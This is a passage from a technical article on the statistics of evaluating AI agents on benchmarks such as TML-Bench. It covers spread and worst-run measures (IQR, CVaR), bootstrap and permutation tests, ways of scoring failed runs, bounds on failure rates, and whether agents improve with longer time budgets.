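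The order reverses when scores are strongly skewed. In one of the more skewed cases that Arachchige and colleagues considered for the lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the coefficient of variation has a constant of 4.67, compared with 1.62 for the IQR and 0.91 for the MAD. The robust measures are therefore more precise when bad runs are common and extreme, but less precise when the agent performs consistently.

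With a standard error of 52%, the large-sample formula on a logarithmic scale, which Arachchige and colleagues use, gives a 95% interval from the estimate divided by 2.8 to the estimate multiplied by 2.8. Nemotron-3-Nano's 0.17 on exam scores could then reflect a true value anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48, and TNG-R1T2-Chimera's 0.43 a true value from 0.15 to 1.2. The ratio of TNG-R1T2-Chimera's true value to Nemotron-3-Nano's could lie between about 0.6 and 11. The five-run figures are therefore weak evidence that Nemotron-3-Nano was the steadier of the two, even without allowing for their different budgets.

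The difference between the foot-traffic values of 1.41 and 1.44 is far too small to mean anything. The evidence that both are large is stronger, because if Pinchuk used R7, two or more runs must have been far above the median.

Precision improves slowly with more runs. By the same formula, reducing the standard error to 20% takes about 35 runs per setting, and reducing it to 10% takes about 138. Even with samples of 50, the smallest size Arachchige and colleagues simulated, their 95% intervals for the IQR-based measure were 0.16 wide on average, for normally distributed scores and a true value of about 0.20. For TML-Bench, 50 runs in each of the 120 settings would require 6,000 successful runs, ten times the number used for the published medians.

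Another option, which needs fewer runs, is to combine settings in which an agent's spread is probably similar. Averaging a model's relative IQRs on one competition over the three time limits would reduce the standard error from about 57% to 33%, provided that the true spread is the same at each limit. The spread may well differ, since an agent with only 240 seconds has less time to recover from a bad start. The average would also still miss rare bad runs, because R7 leaves them out of each setting's figure.

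With only five runs per setting, the best supplement to a relative IQR is the list of scores, which takes up little space. Readers can then see whether a relative IQR of 0.65 comes from general variation or from one run that scored 20, and they can recalculate the spread with any quartile rule.

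## Reinforcement learning: measuring the worst runs as well as the spread

An IQR leaves out the worst runs, so a tester who cares about them needs a second measure. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures of both the spread and the worst runs for agents that learn by trial and error. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, six years before TML-Bench, and covers more kinds of variation.

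In reinforcement learning, an agent typically starts out acting almost at random and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A *training run* is the whole learning process from a fresh start, and a *rollout* is one use of the finished policy. A TML-Bench run is more like a rollout, because the language model is already trained when the run begins.

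### Three kinds of variation

Chan and colleagues look at variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between rollouts of a finished policy. For each, they measure both spread and risk. They measure risk with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst results.

| Results compared | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Successive scores in one training run | IQR of the changes between scores | CVaR of the changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
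| Separate training runs | IQR across runs, after smoothing | CVaR of the final scores |
| Rollouts of a finished policy | IQR across rollouts | CVaR across rollouts |

Scores should rise during training, so an IQR of the scores themselves would penalise an agent for learning. Chan and colleagues therefore take the IQR of the changes between successive checks. An agent that scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 has changes of 10, 10 and 10, which have an IQR of zero.

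The *drawdown* is the gap between the current score and the best score so far. An agent that scores 20, 50, 46, 41, 37 and 55 on successive checks never loses more than 5 points from one check to the next, but its drawdown at the fifth check is 13 points. Drawdown could supplement TML-Bench's monotonicity rate, which measures how often a model gets worse with more time but not by how much. The invented model P, with foot-traffic errors of 60, 66 and 64, would have drawdowns of 0, 6 and 4.

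### The average of the worst runs

Chan and colleagues define CVaR as

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ]

where X is the score, E means the average, and VaR_α (the value at risk) is the score that marks off the lowest fraction α of the distribution. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst fifth of the scores. For prediction errors, the worst fifth is the highest fifth.

The table shows two invented agents with scores out of 100, where higher is better. The IQRs use the quartile rule R7.

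| Agent | Ten scores, worst first | Median | IQR | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70, 72, 74, 74, 76, 78, 80, 80, 82, 84 | 77 | 6 | 71 |
| D | 0, 10, 74, 74, 76, 78, 80, 80, 82, 84 | 77 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents have a relative IQR of 0.08, although D fails almost completely in two runs out of ten. D's CVaR is 5, compared with 71 for C.

CVaR depends heavily on α. D's CVaR is 0 with α = 0.1 and 46.8 with α = 0.5, so a CVaR means little unless the tester also gives α. Chan and colleagues list settings that researchers should report, such as the length of the training runs, but they do not include α.

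The number of runs limits the choice of α. With five runs and α = 0.2, CVaR is the worst score. With α = 0.05, it takes at least 20 runs for one to fall in the worst 5%. CVaR also can't reflect failures that didn't occur in the tested runs.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) argues against two simpler alternatives to CVaR, a percentile and the single worst score. A percentile ignores how bad the results are beyond the cutoff, and a single worst result may be an isolated outlier. The paper used language models to write rules for allocating work and machines in data centres. In three case studies, selecting rules by CVaR gave 46–62% larger improvements on the worst 5% of inputs than selecting them by the 95th percentile.

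Tied scores cause a problem with the formula. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) warns that this definition can violate standard consistency conditions for a risk measure unless the distribution is continuous. Suppose an agent passes nine of ten runs and α = 0.2. The value at risk is then 1, and because every score is at or below 1, the formula averages all ten runs and gives 0.9. Averaging exactly the worst two runs gives 0.5, which is what most people would expect. Pass-or-fail benchmarks should therefore average exactly the worst α fraction of runs.

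### Why the IQR, and what to divide it by

Chan and colleagues chose the IQR over the standard deviation because training scores rarely follow a bell curve. The scores often form two clusters, one near the starting level, from runs that learned little, and one near the level that successful runs reach.

Later evidence supports this. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated-robot tasks. A statistical test found that the results departed significantly from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO's runs failed, and these failures clustered more than one standard deviation from the mean.

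Tanaka and Mahmood propose dividing the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which is wider than the IQR, by the difference between the task's highest and lowest possible scores (or observed scores where the limits are unknown). On a scale from 0 to 100, this gives about 12% for agent C and 79% for agent D, so it reflects D's failures. The measure needs many runs, because with only five, the 5th percentile is close to the worst score. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that it is less suitable when each run is expensive, as with large language models.

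To compare agents whose scores differ in size, Chan and colleagues divide by the range of performance during training:

normalised IQR = IQR / (P95 − P0)

Here P95 is the 95th percentile of performance and P0 is the score at the start of training. The range between them may not be available for a finished policy, in which case Chan and colleagues fall back on dividing by the median. This gives the relative IQR that Pinchuk later reported for TML-Bench. The range is the better denominator because, unlike the median, it does not depend on where the scale's zero is.

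### Good medians, poor reliability

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per algorithm on each task and 30 rollouts of each trained policy. They also analysed existing data on four algorithms trained on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. They ranked the algorithms within each task on each measure and then averaged the ranks, because scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

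During training on the robot tasks, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG) had the best median performance, and SAC did better than TD3 on every reliability measure. After learning, however, both did relatively poorly on all the reliability measures. The result after learning is the most relevant to language-model agents because it concerns repeated use of a finished policy.

On the Atari games, a version of the Rainbow algorithm had significantly better median performance than IQN (implicit quantile networks). IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, but not all of those differences were statistically significant.

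These results are good evidence that a high median does not guarantee reliability. They are weaker evidence of how large the differences are, because an average rank doesn't show whether one algorithm varies slightly more than another or ten times as much. Averages can also hide exceptions. SAC's training runs were at least as consistent as TD3's on most robot tasks but slightly less consistent on HalfCheetah, a running task.

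### Bootstrap intervals

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a statistic would change if the tester repeated the experiment. It treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. For the spread across training runs, Chan and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. For each algorithm and task, draw runs at random from the observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
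2. Compute the IQR of each new set, rank the algorithms within each task and average the ranks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

This procedure is almost uninformative for the IQR of five runs on a single task. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five runs from five. If the scores are all different, 305 of these draws (9.8%) have an R7 IQR of zero, because copies of one run fill the middle three places. Another 110 (3.5%) have an IQR equal to the full range of the scores. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the exact 95% interval always goes from zero to the full range. The interval for invented agent B's house-price errors at 10 minutes is 0 to 36.

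A bootstrap also can't produce a score worse than the worst one observed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the DQN algorithm does very badly in about 5% of training runs. The chance of seeing none of these bad runs is about 60% with ten runs and 77% with five. In one set of ten that included none, several standard confidence intervals for the average were too optimistic.

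Chan and colleagues' Atari intervals are more informative because they are based on ranks averaged over 60 games, with 300 training runs per algorithm, whereas TML-Bench's medians use 60 successful runs per model from only four competitions.

### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* is used to check whether a difference between two agents could be luck. If the agents behaved identically, it wouldn't matter which agent produced which run. The tester therefore pools the runs, splits them randomly into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the difference. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of recomputed differences at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

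Chan and colleagues apply this test to differences in average rank. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because comparing many pairs will probably produce some significant differences by chance.

We can do the test exactly for invented agents A and B on house prices at 10 minutes, where their IQRs were 2 and 15. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five, 12 give a difference in IQR of 13 or more, so the p-value is 12/252, or 0.048. B had the two best and the two worst of the ten scores, so its runs could hardly have been more spread out compared with A's. Even so, the result is barely significant, and it would not be significant if we halved the threshold to correct for two comparisons.

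Tests of average performance can reach lower p-values, but the number of runs still sets a minimum. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) notes that with three runs per method, a one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 1/20. With five runs, the minimum is 1/252, or 2/252 (0.008) for a two-sided test. Ten models, as in TML-Bench, form 45 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, requires a p-value of at most 0.0011 for each pair. With five runs per model, no two-sided permutation test on one setting could meet that requirement, however different the models were.

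Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often common tests give the right answer. They advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm and permutation tests with fewer than 10. They prefer Welch's t-test, which compares two averages. In their simulations with normally distributed scores and five runs per algorithm, it detected a true difference of one standard deviation 27% of the time and one of two standard deviations 77% of the time. With 20 runs, it detected the smaller difference 86% of the time.

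A tester can decide how many runs to do as results come in. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a permutation test that can start with five runs per agent and add five more each time the result is unclear, up to a maximum. Its thresholds account for the repeated testing. Five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah, but 30 each were not enough on Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot.

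### A few runs on many tasks

Researchers often try to make up for having few runs by using many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works on 26 Atari games. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with less computing power might have reported.

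The usual summary, the median of the average scores on the 26 games, varied a great deal. The analysis suggests that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR was ahead in the published figures, which came from five runs of each. Even when Agarwal and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself, using 100 runs each time, the two medians could differ by 20%.

Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100. That is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival.

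Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples runs separately within each game and then computes one summary across all games. Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. They found that confidence intervals computed this way need about 5–10 runs per game to be accurate, compared with at least 20–30 for an interval on a single game. They also recommend replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores, which varies less from one set of runs to another.

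The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but it discards the worst quarter of the scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this can hide real faults. In a simulated moon landing, for example, some DQN agents flew away. A benchmark that reports the interquartile mean should therefore report CVaR as well.

Researchers who test language-model agents often resample tasks instead of runs. This shows whether a result depends on the choice of tasks, but not how much it would change in a second test on the same tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured that change by running an unchanged agent twice on the same retail tasks, three days apart. The average success rate did not change, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 percentage points. The paper therefore treats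 a difference of a few points on those tasks as run-to-run variation, even if the interval for that difference excludes zero.

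## Automated machine-learning tools: counting the runs that fail

Measures of spread are calculated from scores, so they leave out runs that crash. A benchmark therefore also needs the run success rate, which is the share of attempted runs that end in a valid result. Tests of automated machine-learning (AutoML) tools show why this rate matters. An AutoML tool takes a data table, tries many prediction models on it and returns the best one it finds within a time limit. Agents in TML-Bench do much the same job, but an AutoML tool follows a fixed search procedure and uses no language model.

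*AutoMLBench* (Eldeeb, Maher and colleagues, 2022) tested six AutoML tools on 100 datasets. Two of the tools came in several versions, making ten versions in all. Each version ran ten times per dataset at each of four time limits (10, 30, 60 and 240 minutes), for more than 40,000 runs in total. A run that went more than 10% over its limit counted as failed. Runs were scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The tools date from 2013 to 2019, so the results are out of date, but the problem of counting failures has not changed.

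### A high average from fewer than half the datasets

Eldeeb and colleagues reported the mean score of the finished runs and a combined score:

combined score = mean × N / T

N is the number of runs that succeeded and T is the number attempted, so dividing the combined score by the mean gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Tool | Limit | Mean of finished runs | Share finished | Combined score |
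|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPOT | 10 min | 0.890 | 43% | 0.383 |
| TPOT | 240 min | 0.888 | 89% | 0.790 |
| AutoSKLearn | 10 min | 0.868 | 99% | 0.859 |
| AutoSKLearn | 240 min | 0.884 | 99% | 0.875 |
| Recipe | 10 min | 0.764 | 33% | 0.252 |
| Recipe | 240 min | 0.759 | 85% | 0.645 |

At 10 minutes, TPOT had the highest mean of the ten versions but ranked ninth on the combined score. Another 230 minutes did not improve its mean, but more than doubled the share of its runs that finished.

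The 43% is probably a share of datasets, not individual runs. Eldeeb and colleagues counted a dataset as failed if five or more of its ten attempts failed, and the shares in the table are all whole percentages of 100 datasets. This cut-off treats six successes out of ten as complete success and five as complete failure, so if the 43% is a share of datasets, TPOT's run success rate at 10 minutes could be anywhere from 26% to 72%. The low figure assumes six successful attempts on each of 43 datasets and none on the other 57. The high figure assumes ten on each of the 43 and five on each of the others.

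Eldeeb and colleagues also counted the datasets on which each tool's score rose or fell by more than 1% when it had more time. When the limit went from 30 to 60 minutes, ATM gained on 15 datasets, lost on 20 and stayed about the same on 34. Its average gain was 5.0% and its average loss 6.7%. The difference between the two limits was not statistically significant across the datasets (p = 0.499), so the losses are not good evidence that more time hurt ATM overall.

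| Change in limit | ATM: gained / same / lost | TPOT: gained / same / lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 min | 19 / 33 / 15 | 7 / 29 / 4 |
| 30 to 60 min | 15 / 34 / 20 | 6 / 42 / 8 |
| 60 to 240 min | 21 / 39 / 17 | 18 / 47 / 5 |

The rows add up to fewer than 100 because the counts apparently leave out datasets on which the tool failed at either time limit. The counts therefore don't reflect the main benefit of a longer limit for TPOT, which was that it failed on fewer datasets.

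*AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) ran nine AutoML tools on 104 tasks with time limits of one and four hours. The tools ran out of memory or time more often with the longer limit, possibly because they built larger models or stored more of them.

### Three ways to score a failed run

Gijsbers and colleagues reject the simplest treatment of failed runs, which is to leave them out, because failures do not happen at random. In their tests, failures were linked to large datasets and to datasets with very uneven classes. These datasets may also be harder, in which case a tool that crashes on them would have its average calculated from easier tasks.

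Another way to treat failed runs is to score them as zero, as the combined score of Eldeeb and colleagues does. It multiplies the mean score of the N finished runs by N/T, where T is the total number of runs. This gives the sum of the finished scores divided by T, which is the average over all runs with failures counted as zero. The formula works only when higher scores are better. With an error measure, a model that had an RMSE of 8.70 on the exam task and finished half its runs would get a combined score of 4.35, which would look like an excellent result.

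Gijsbers and colleagues instead give a failed run the score of a *constant predictor*, which makes the same prediction for every row. It predicts the average of the training answers when the target is a number, and how common each category is when the target is a category. This works whether lower or higher scores are better. They considered using a random forest, a standard prediction method, as the fallback, but training one takes a long time on large datasets, and a tool that crashed would get credit for training it did not do.

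*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) provides real results for comparing the treatments. It had language-model agents improve machine-learning programs, with three runs per task. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen3-14B produced a valid result in two of the three runs. One table in the paper counts the failed run as zero, and another leaves it out. The constant-predictor row below assumes that the three answers are equally common, which gives an accuracy of 0.333.

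| Treatment of the failed run | Scores averaged | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | about 0.835, 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.002 |
| Zero | about 0.835, 0.835, 0 | 0.557 | 0.482 |
| Constant predictor | about 0.835, 0.835, 0.333 | 0.668 | 0.290 |

The combined score is 0.835 × 2/3 = 0.557, the same as the mean with a zero.

The two valid runs scored almost the same, but counting the failed run as zero makes the standard deviation about 240 times as large. When one run of n fails and the others all score about the same, the standard deviation is close to d/√n, where d is the gap between a normal score and the score assigned to the failure. Here that is 0.835/√3 = 0.482. The standard deviation therefore depends on the number of runs and the assigned score, and barely reflects how much the valid runs' scores vary.

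Leaving failures out can mislead in the opposite direction, by making results look more consistent than they are. On the Mountain Car task, Qwen3-8B had one valid run out of three, and the table of valid runs gives its result as 48.717 ± 0.000. The spread is zero because there is only one score. Counting the two failures as zeros changes the result to 16.240 ± 28.129.

The way we score failed runs can also change which model ranks higher. After training on the data that Cai and colleagues generated, Qwen3-14B finished all three MNLI runs with a mean of 0.735. The untrained model failed one of its three runs. Its mean is 0.835 if we leave that run out, 0.557 if we count it as zero, and 0.668 if we score it as a constant prediction. The untrained model therefore ranks higher only if we exclude the failed run or give it a score above 0.535. Three runs per model are too few to establish which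 is better, however we score the failure.

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) found that many benchmark studies do not report how they handled missing scores, and that there was no guidance on the matter. One rule it examines gives a method the worst possible score on a dataset if more than 20% of its attempts fail, so one extra failure can make the score jump to that value. Another rule avoids this jump by using a weighted formula that approaches the ordinary mean as failures become rarer.

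The best score to substitute for a failed run depends on what a user would do after the failure. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) notes that an analyst whose method fails will usually try another one, so substituting the score of a simple fallback resembles real use. But a low average could then come from either poor results or frequent failures. The paper recommends making the comparison both with failures left out and with them replaced. If a benchmark also reports the run success rate, readers can see why the two results differ.

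### Testing until the fifth success

TML-Bench reports the earliest five successful runs in each setting, which leaves it unclear how many runs to divide by when calculating the success rate. An agent that finishes 60% of its runs needs about 8.3 attempts on average (5/0.6) to get five successes.

If the benchmark publishes the number of attempts, readers can calculate a success rate. But when testing stops at the fifth success, the last attempt is always a success, so dividing successes by attempts overestimates the true rate on average. For an agent with a true rate of 60%, the average estimate is about 64.5%.

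The correction is to leave out that last attempt:

estimated success rate = (successes − 1) / (attempts − 1)

In the earlier bank-task example, the fifth success came on the seventh attempt, so the plain ratio is 5/7, or 71%, and the corrected one is 4/6, or 67%. The corrected estimate is right on average, but any single estimate from five successes is still rough. An agent with a true success rate of 60% has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which would give a corrected estimate of 100%.

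The bias shrinks when a benchmark adds up the attempts across settings before dividing. With 12 settings and five successes in each, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time makes about 100 attempts. Dividing the 60 successes by the total number of attempts gives about 60.4% on average, whereas averaging the 12 separate plain ratios gives 64.5%. A benchmark can avoid the bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting all of them.

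Requiring five successes in every setting also keeps the least reliable agents out of the results. Suppose a tester allows at most ten attempts per setting. An agent with a 60% success rate has an 83% chance of reaching five successes in one setting, but only about an 11% chance of doing so in all 12. An agent with a 90% success rate is almost certain to qualify. The published success rates then cover only the agents that qualified, so they understate how often agents fail in general. Listing the agents that did not qualify, with their attempts and failures, would fix this.

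### How much a clean record proves

An agent with no failures in its test may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, U, is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
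| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 604 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with an agent that fails almost half the time. TML-Bench has 60 successes for each model, and even 60 out of 60 would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 20. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n approximates the limit well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the exact formula to show that a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 2,995 clean cases. At 20 minutes each, 2,995 agent runs would take almost 1,000 hours.

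A failure during the test raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Of the invented agents in the first section, A finished all 20 runs and B finished 19, so the 95% upper limits on their failure rates are 14% and 22%. B may well be as reliable as A, and 20 runs are too few to tell.

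These limits assume that runs are independent and equally likely to fail, but neither assumption is safe. In the tests by Gijsbers and colleagues, one version of the tool MLJAR failed 284 times because of faults in its code, almost always from one of three distinct errors. If an agent has a fault that always shows up in one setting and never in another, five runs in the same setting give little more information than one. In the extreme case, 60 runs without a failure over 12 settings count as only 12 runs, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to 22%.

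The runs must also resemble the ones the user cares about. A tool that never failed on four Kaggle competitions may still fail often on a table ten times as large, or with a later version of the model.

### Agent failures and everyone else's

A comparison of agents should not penalize them for outages at the company hosting the model or crashes in the harness, and such failures are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, filtered out about 27% of the original trials as infrastructure errors. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) lists 768 scored runs for eight agents and another 341 that ended in failed calls to the model, cancellations or infrastructure errors. It replaced or continued those 341 runs, but counted timeouts and running out of memory against the agent.

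If a harness does not record the cause of each failure, an outage can be counted as an agent's decision. *MANGO Arena* (2026) had language models run companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, as did 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. The harness treated each failed call as an order for zero goods and logged it as a rule violation. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests per minute and stopped once the harness stayed within it. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round. Each time, it used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer, so these are better counted as the agent's own failures.

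It helps to separate failures that happen before the agent starts from those that happen after. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, repeats a run if setup fails before the agent starts. After that, any damage the agent does counts against it, and a run scores zero if the system is too broken to check. Otherwise, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

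Benchmarks also treat late runs differently, and two success rates are comparable only if the benchmarks use the same rule. With a 60-minute limit, a run that takes 70 minutes fails under Eldeeb and colleagues' rule, which allows 66 minutes, but not under that of Gijsbers and colleagues, which allows an extra hour. Pinchuk allows a small grace period, after which a late run counts as a timeout even if it left a valid submission. Terminal-Bench grades whatever a timed-out agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass.

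Excluding runs that end in provider outages can itself bias the results. Suppose each call to the model has a 1% chance of a fatal provider error. A run with 20 calls then has an 82% chance of avoiding such an error, while a run with 100 calls has only a 37% chance. If an agent makes more calls when a task is going badly, the remaining runs will include too many easy successes. Repeating the failed runs does not remove this bias, because longer repeats are also more likely to be excluded.

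The number of missing runs is therefore worth reporting. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines *coverage* as the number of scored runs divided by the number planned, and reports 2,062 out of 2,073, or 99.5%, for its additional experiments. The 11 missing runs could change an overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point. With 27% missing, an agent that passes 60% of the scored runs could have an overall rate anywhere from 44%, if all the missing runs would have failed, to 71%, if they would all have passed. Someone choosing a service should probably count outages as failures, since they will experience outages too.

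### Valid results that are wrong or harmful

A run can count as successful even if its predictions are very poor, as with invented agent B's error of 81, or if a software fault has made its result meaningless. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined programs that rank the possible causes of faults in online services. After a change in software it relied on, one program, CausalRCA, returned the causes in the order of the input file's columns in every case tested. The benchmark scored these rankings as usual. A duplicated column in 50 data files also cut the accuracy of another program, CIRCA, from 0.672 to 0.432 on one set of cases. Neither fault raised an error or reduced coverage, but comparing each ranking with the column order exposed both.

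The success criterion may be narrow. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated descriptions of engineered systems into a formal modelling language. Only 51% of 604 cases followed the language's rules at the first attempt, but all 604 did after a checker returned errors for the model to fix. At 95% confidence, this puts the rate of rule-breaking output after correction below about 0.5% for similar cases. That limit does not cover errors of meaning, because a translation can follow every rule and still describe the wrong system.

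Harm, such as the erased sales records in the earlier example, needs a separate measure. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) scores trust separately from task completion, so an agent that finishes a task can still fail on trust.

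## Does more time help? Monotonicity in TML-Bench and later agent tests

The monotonicity rate compares an agent's results across time budgets, while score spread and run success rate each describe a single budget. Pinchuk counts a curve as monotone if the five-run median does not get worse when the budget rises from 240 to 600 seconds or from 600 to 1,200. In TML-Bench, 23 of the 40 curves (57.5%) were monotone.

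Pinchuk also reports that the median model was monotone in 62.5% of competitions. Each model had four competitions, so its own rate must be a multiple of 25%. With ten models, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth rates, so a median of 62.5% means that five models were monotone in at most two competitions and five in at least three.

### What chance alone would produce

Suppose extra time made no difference. The three medians on a curve would then differ only by luck, and all six possible orders would be equally likely. Only one of the six goes from worst to best, so a sixth of the curves would still be monotone. With k budgets there are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 orders, so

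chance level = 1 / k!

The rate expected by chance is 50% for two budgets, 16.7% for three and 4.2% for four. A rate of 57.5% is well above chance with three budgets but close to it with two. Removing a budget from a benchmark can raise its monotonicity rate but never lower it, because a curve that never worsens still never worsens with one point missing, so rates from benchmarks with different numbers of budgets are not comparable.

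In TML-Bench, chance alone would make about 7 of the 40 curves monotone, and the probability of at least the 23 observed is below one in 100 million. Many of the models therefore really did do better with longer time budgets.

The formula assumes that no two medians are equal. Ties count as monotone, so they raise the chance level. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the median of five runs is either 0 or 1. If both values are equally likely at each of three budgets, four of the eight possible curves never fall, so the chance level is 50% instead of 16.7%.

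### Real gains that noise hides

Noise can also hide a model's real improvement with more time. The table gives the chance that a curve looks monotone when the true score improves by the same amount at each step, assuming normally distributed noise. The gain per step is in standard deviations of the measured median, which show how much the median would vary if the tester repeated the five runs.

| True gain per step | Two budgets | Three budgets |
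|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 34% |
| 1 | 76% | 54% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

If a model gains one standard deviation per step, its three-budget curve looks monotone only about 54% of the time, even though the model improves by two standard deviations over the whole range. This is partly because an unusually bad middle median makes the first step look like a loss, and an unusually good one makes the second step look like a loss.

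Using 20 runs per setting instead of five roughly halves the standard deviation of the median. The same gain then equals two standard deviations, and the curve's chance of passing rises to 84%.

We would expect TML-Bench's 57.5% monotonicity rate if every curve had a true gain of about 1.1 standard deviations per step. We would also expect it if about half the curves improved so strongly that they always passed and the rest did not improve at all. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to pay for longer runs, but the monotonicity rate is the same in both cases.

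The rates for individual models are even weaker evidence, because each comes from four curves. If all ten models were identical and each curve had a 54% chance of looking monotone, then on average two or three models would have at most one monotone curve out of four, and almost four would have at least three. The monotonicity rates alone therefore can't establish Pinchuk's claim that some models improve substantially with time while others stay relatively flat, though it may be true.

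### Time was not the only thing that changed

In TML-Bench, the 1,200-second runs also had different instructions, which focused on XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. A model that improved between 600 and 1,200 seconds may have benefited from the extra time, the advice, or both. A model that got worse may have been following advice that didn't suit the task. Pinchuk acknowledges this problem. Running the XGBoost instructions at 600 seconds as well would help separate the two effects.

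Telling an agent how long it has can change its score, even when the instructions are otherwise the same. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 100 an estimate of the best attainable result. On a task to design an electric aircraft, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7). Yet 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and none of its runs reached the limit.

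The agent could make twelve test flights, and Opus paced them to fit the deadline. It made the last one after a median of 79 minutes with the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes with the four-hour limit. For GLM-5.3, doubling the stated limit from eight hours to sixteen changed neither its score nor its working time of about 1.6 hours. A monotone curve for Opus therefore partly reflects how it plans its time. We can't conclude from a flat curve for GLM-5.3 that more work would be useless, because the model did no more work when it had more time.

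### Three alternatives on the same numbers

The monotonicity rate ignores the size of each change. A tiny rise in error makes a curve fail, while a constant predictor passes because its curve is flat. In TML-Bench this matters most for the road-accident task, where the models' median errors at 1,200 seconds cluster near 0.0562 and many differ by only a few ten-thousandths. If a model's own medians at the three time limits are that close, a trivial change decides whether its curve counts as monotonic.

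The rate also excludes failed runs, because the medians cover only successful ones. It would therefore not reflect an improvement like TPOT's in the AutoML tests, where a longer time limit helped mainly by reducing failures.

The next table compares the monotonicity rule with three other measures for five invented models on the exam task, where lower errors are better.

| Model | Error at 240, 600 and 1,200 s | Monotone | Monotone within 1% | Gain at each step | Kendall's τ |
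|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 9.20, 8.90, 8.70 | Yes | Yes | 0.30, 0.20 | 1 |
| T | 8.90, 8.90, 8.90 | Yes | Yes | 0, 0 | 0 |
| U | 9.20, 8.70, 8.71 | No | Yes | 0.50, −0.01 | 0.33 |
| V | 9.20, 10.40, 8.70 | No | No | −1.20, 1.70 | 0.33 |
| W | 8.70, 8.90, 9.60 | No | No | −0.20, −0.70 | −1 |

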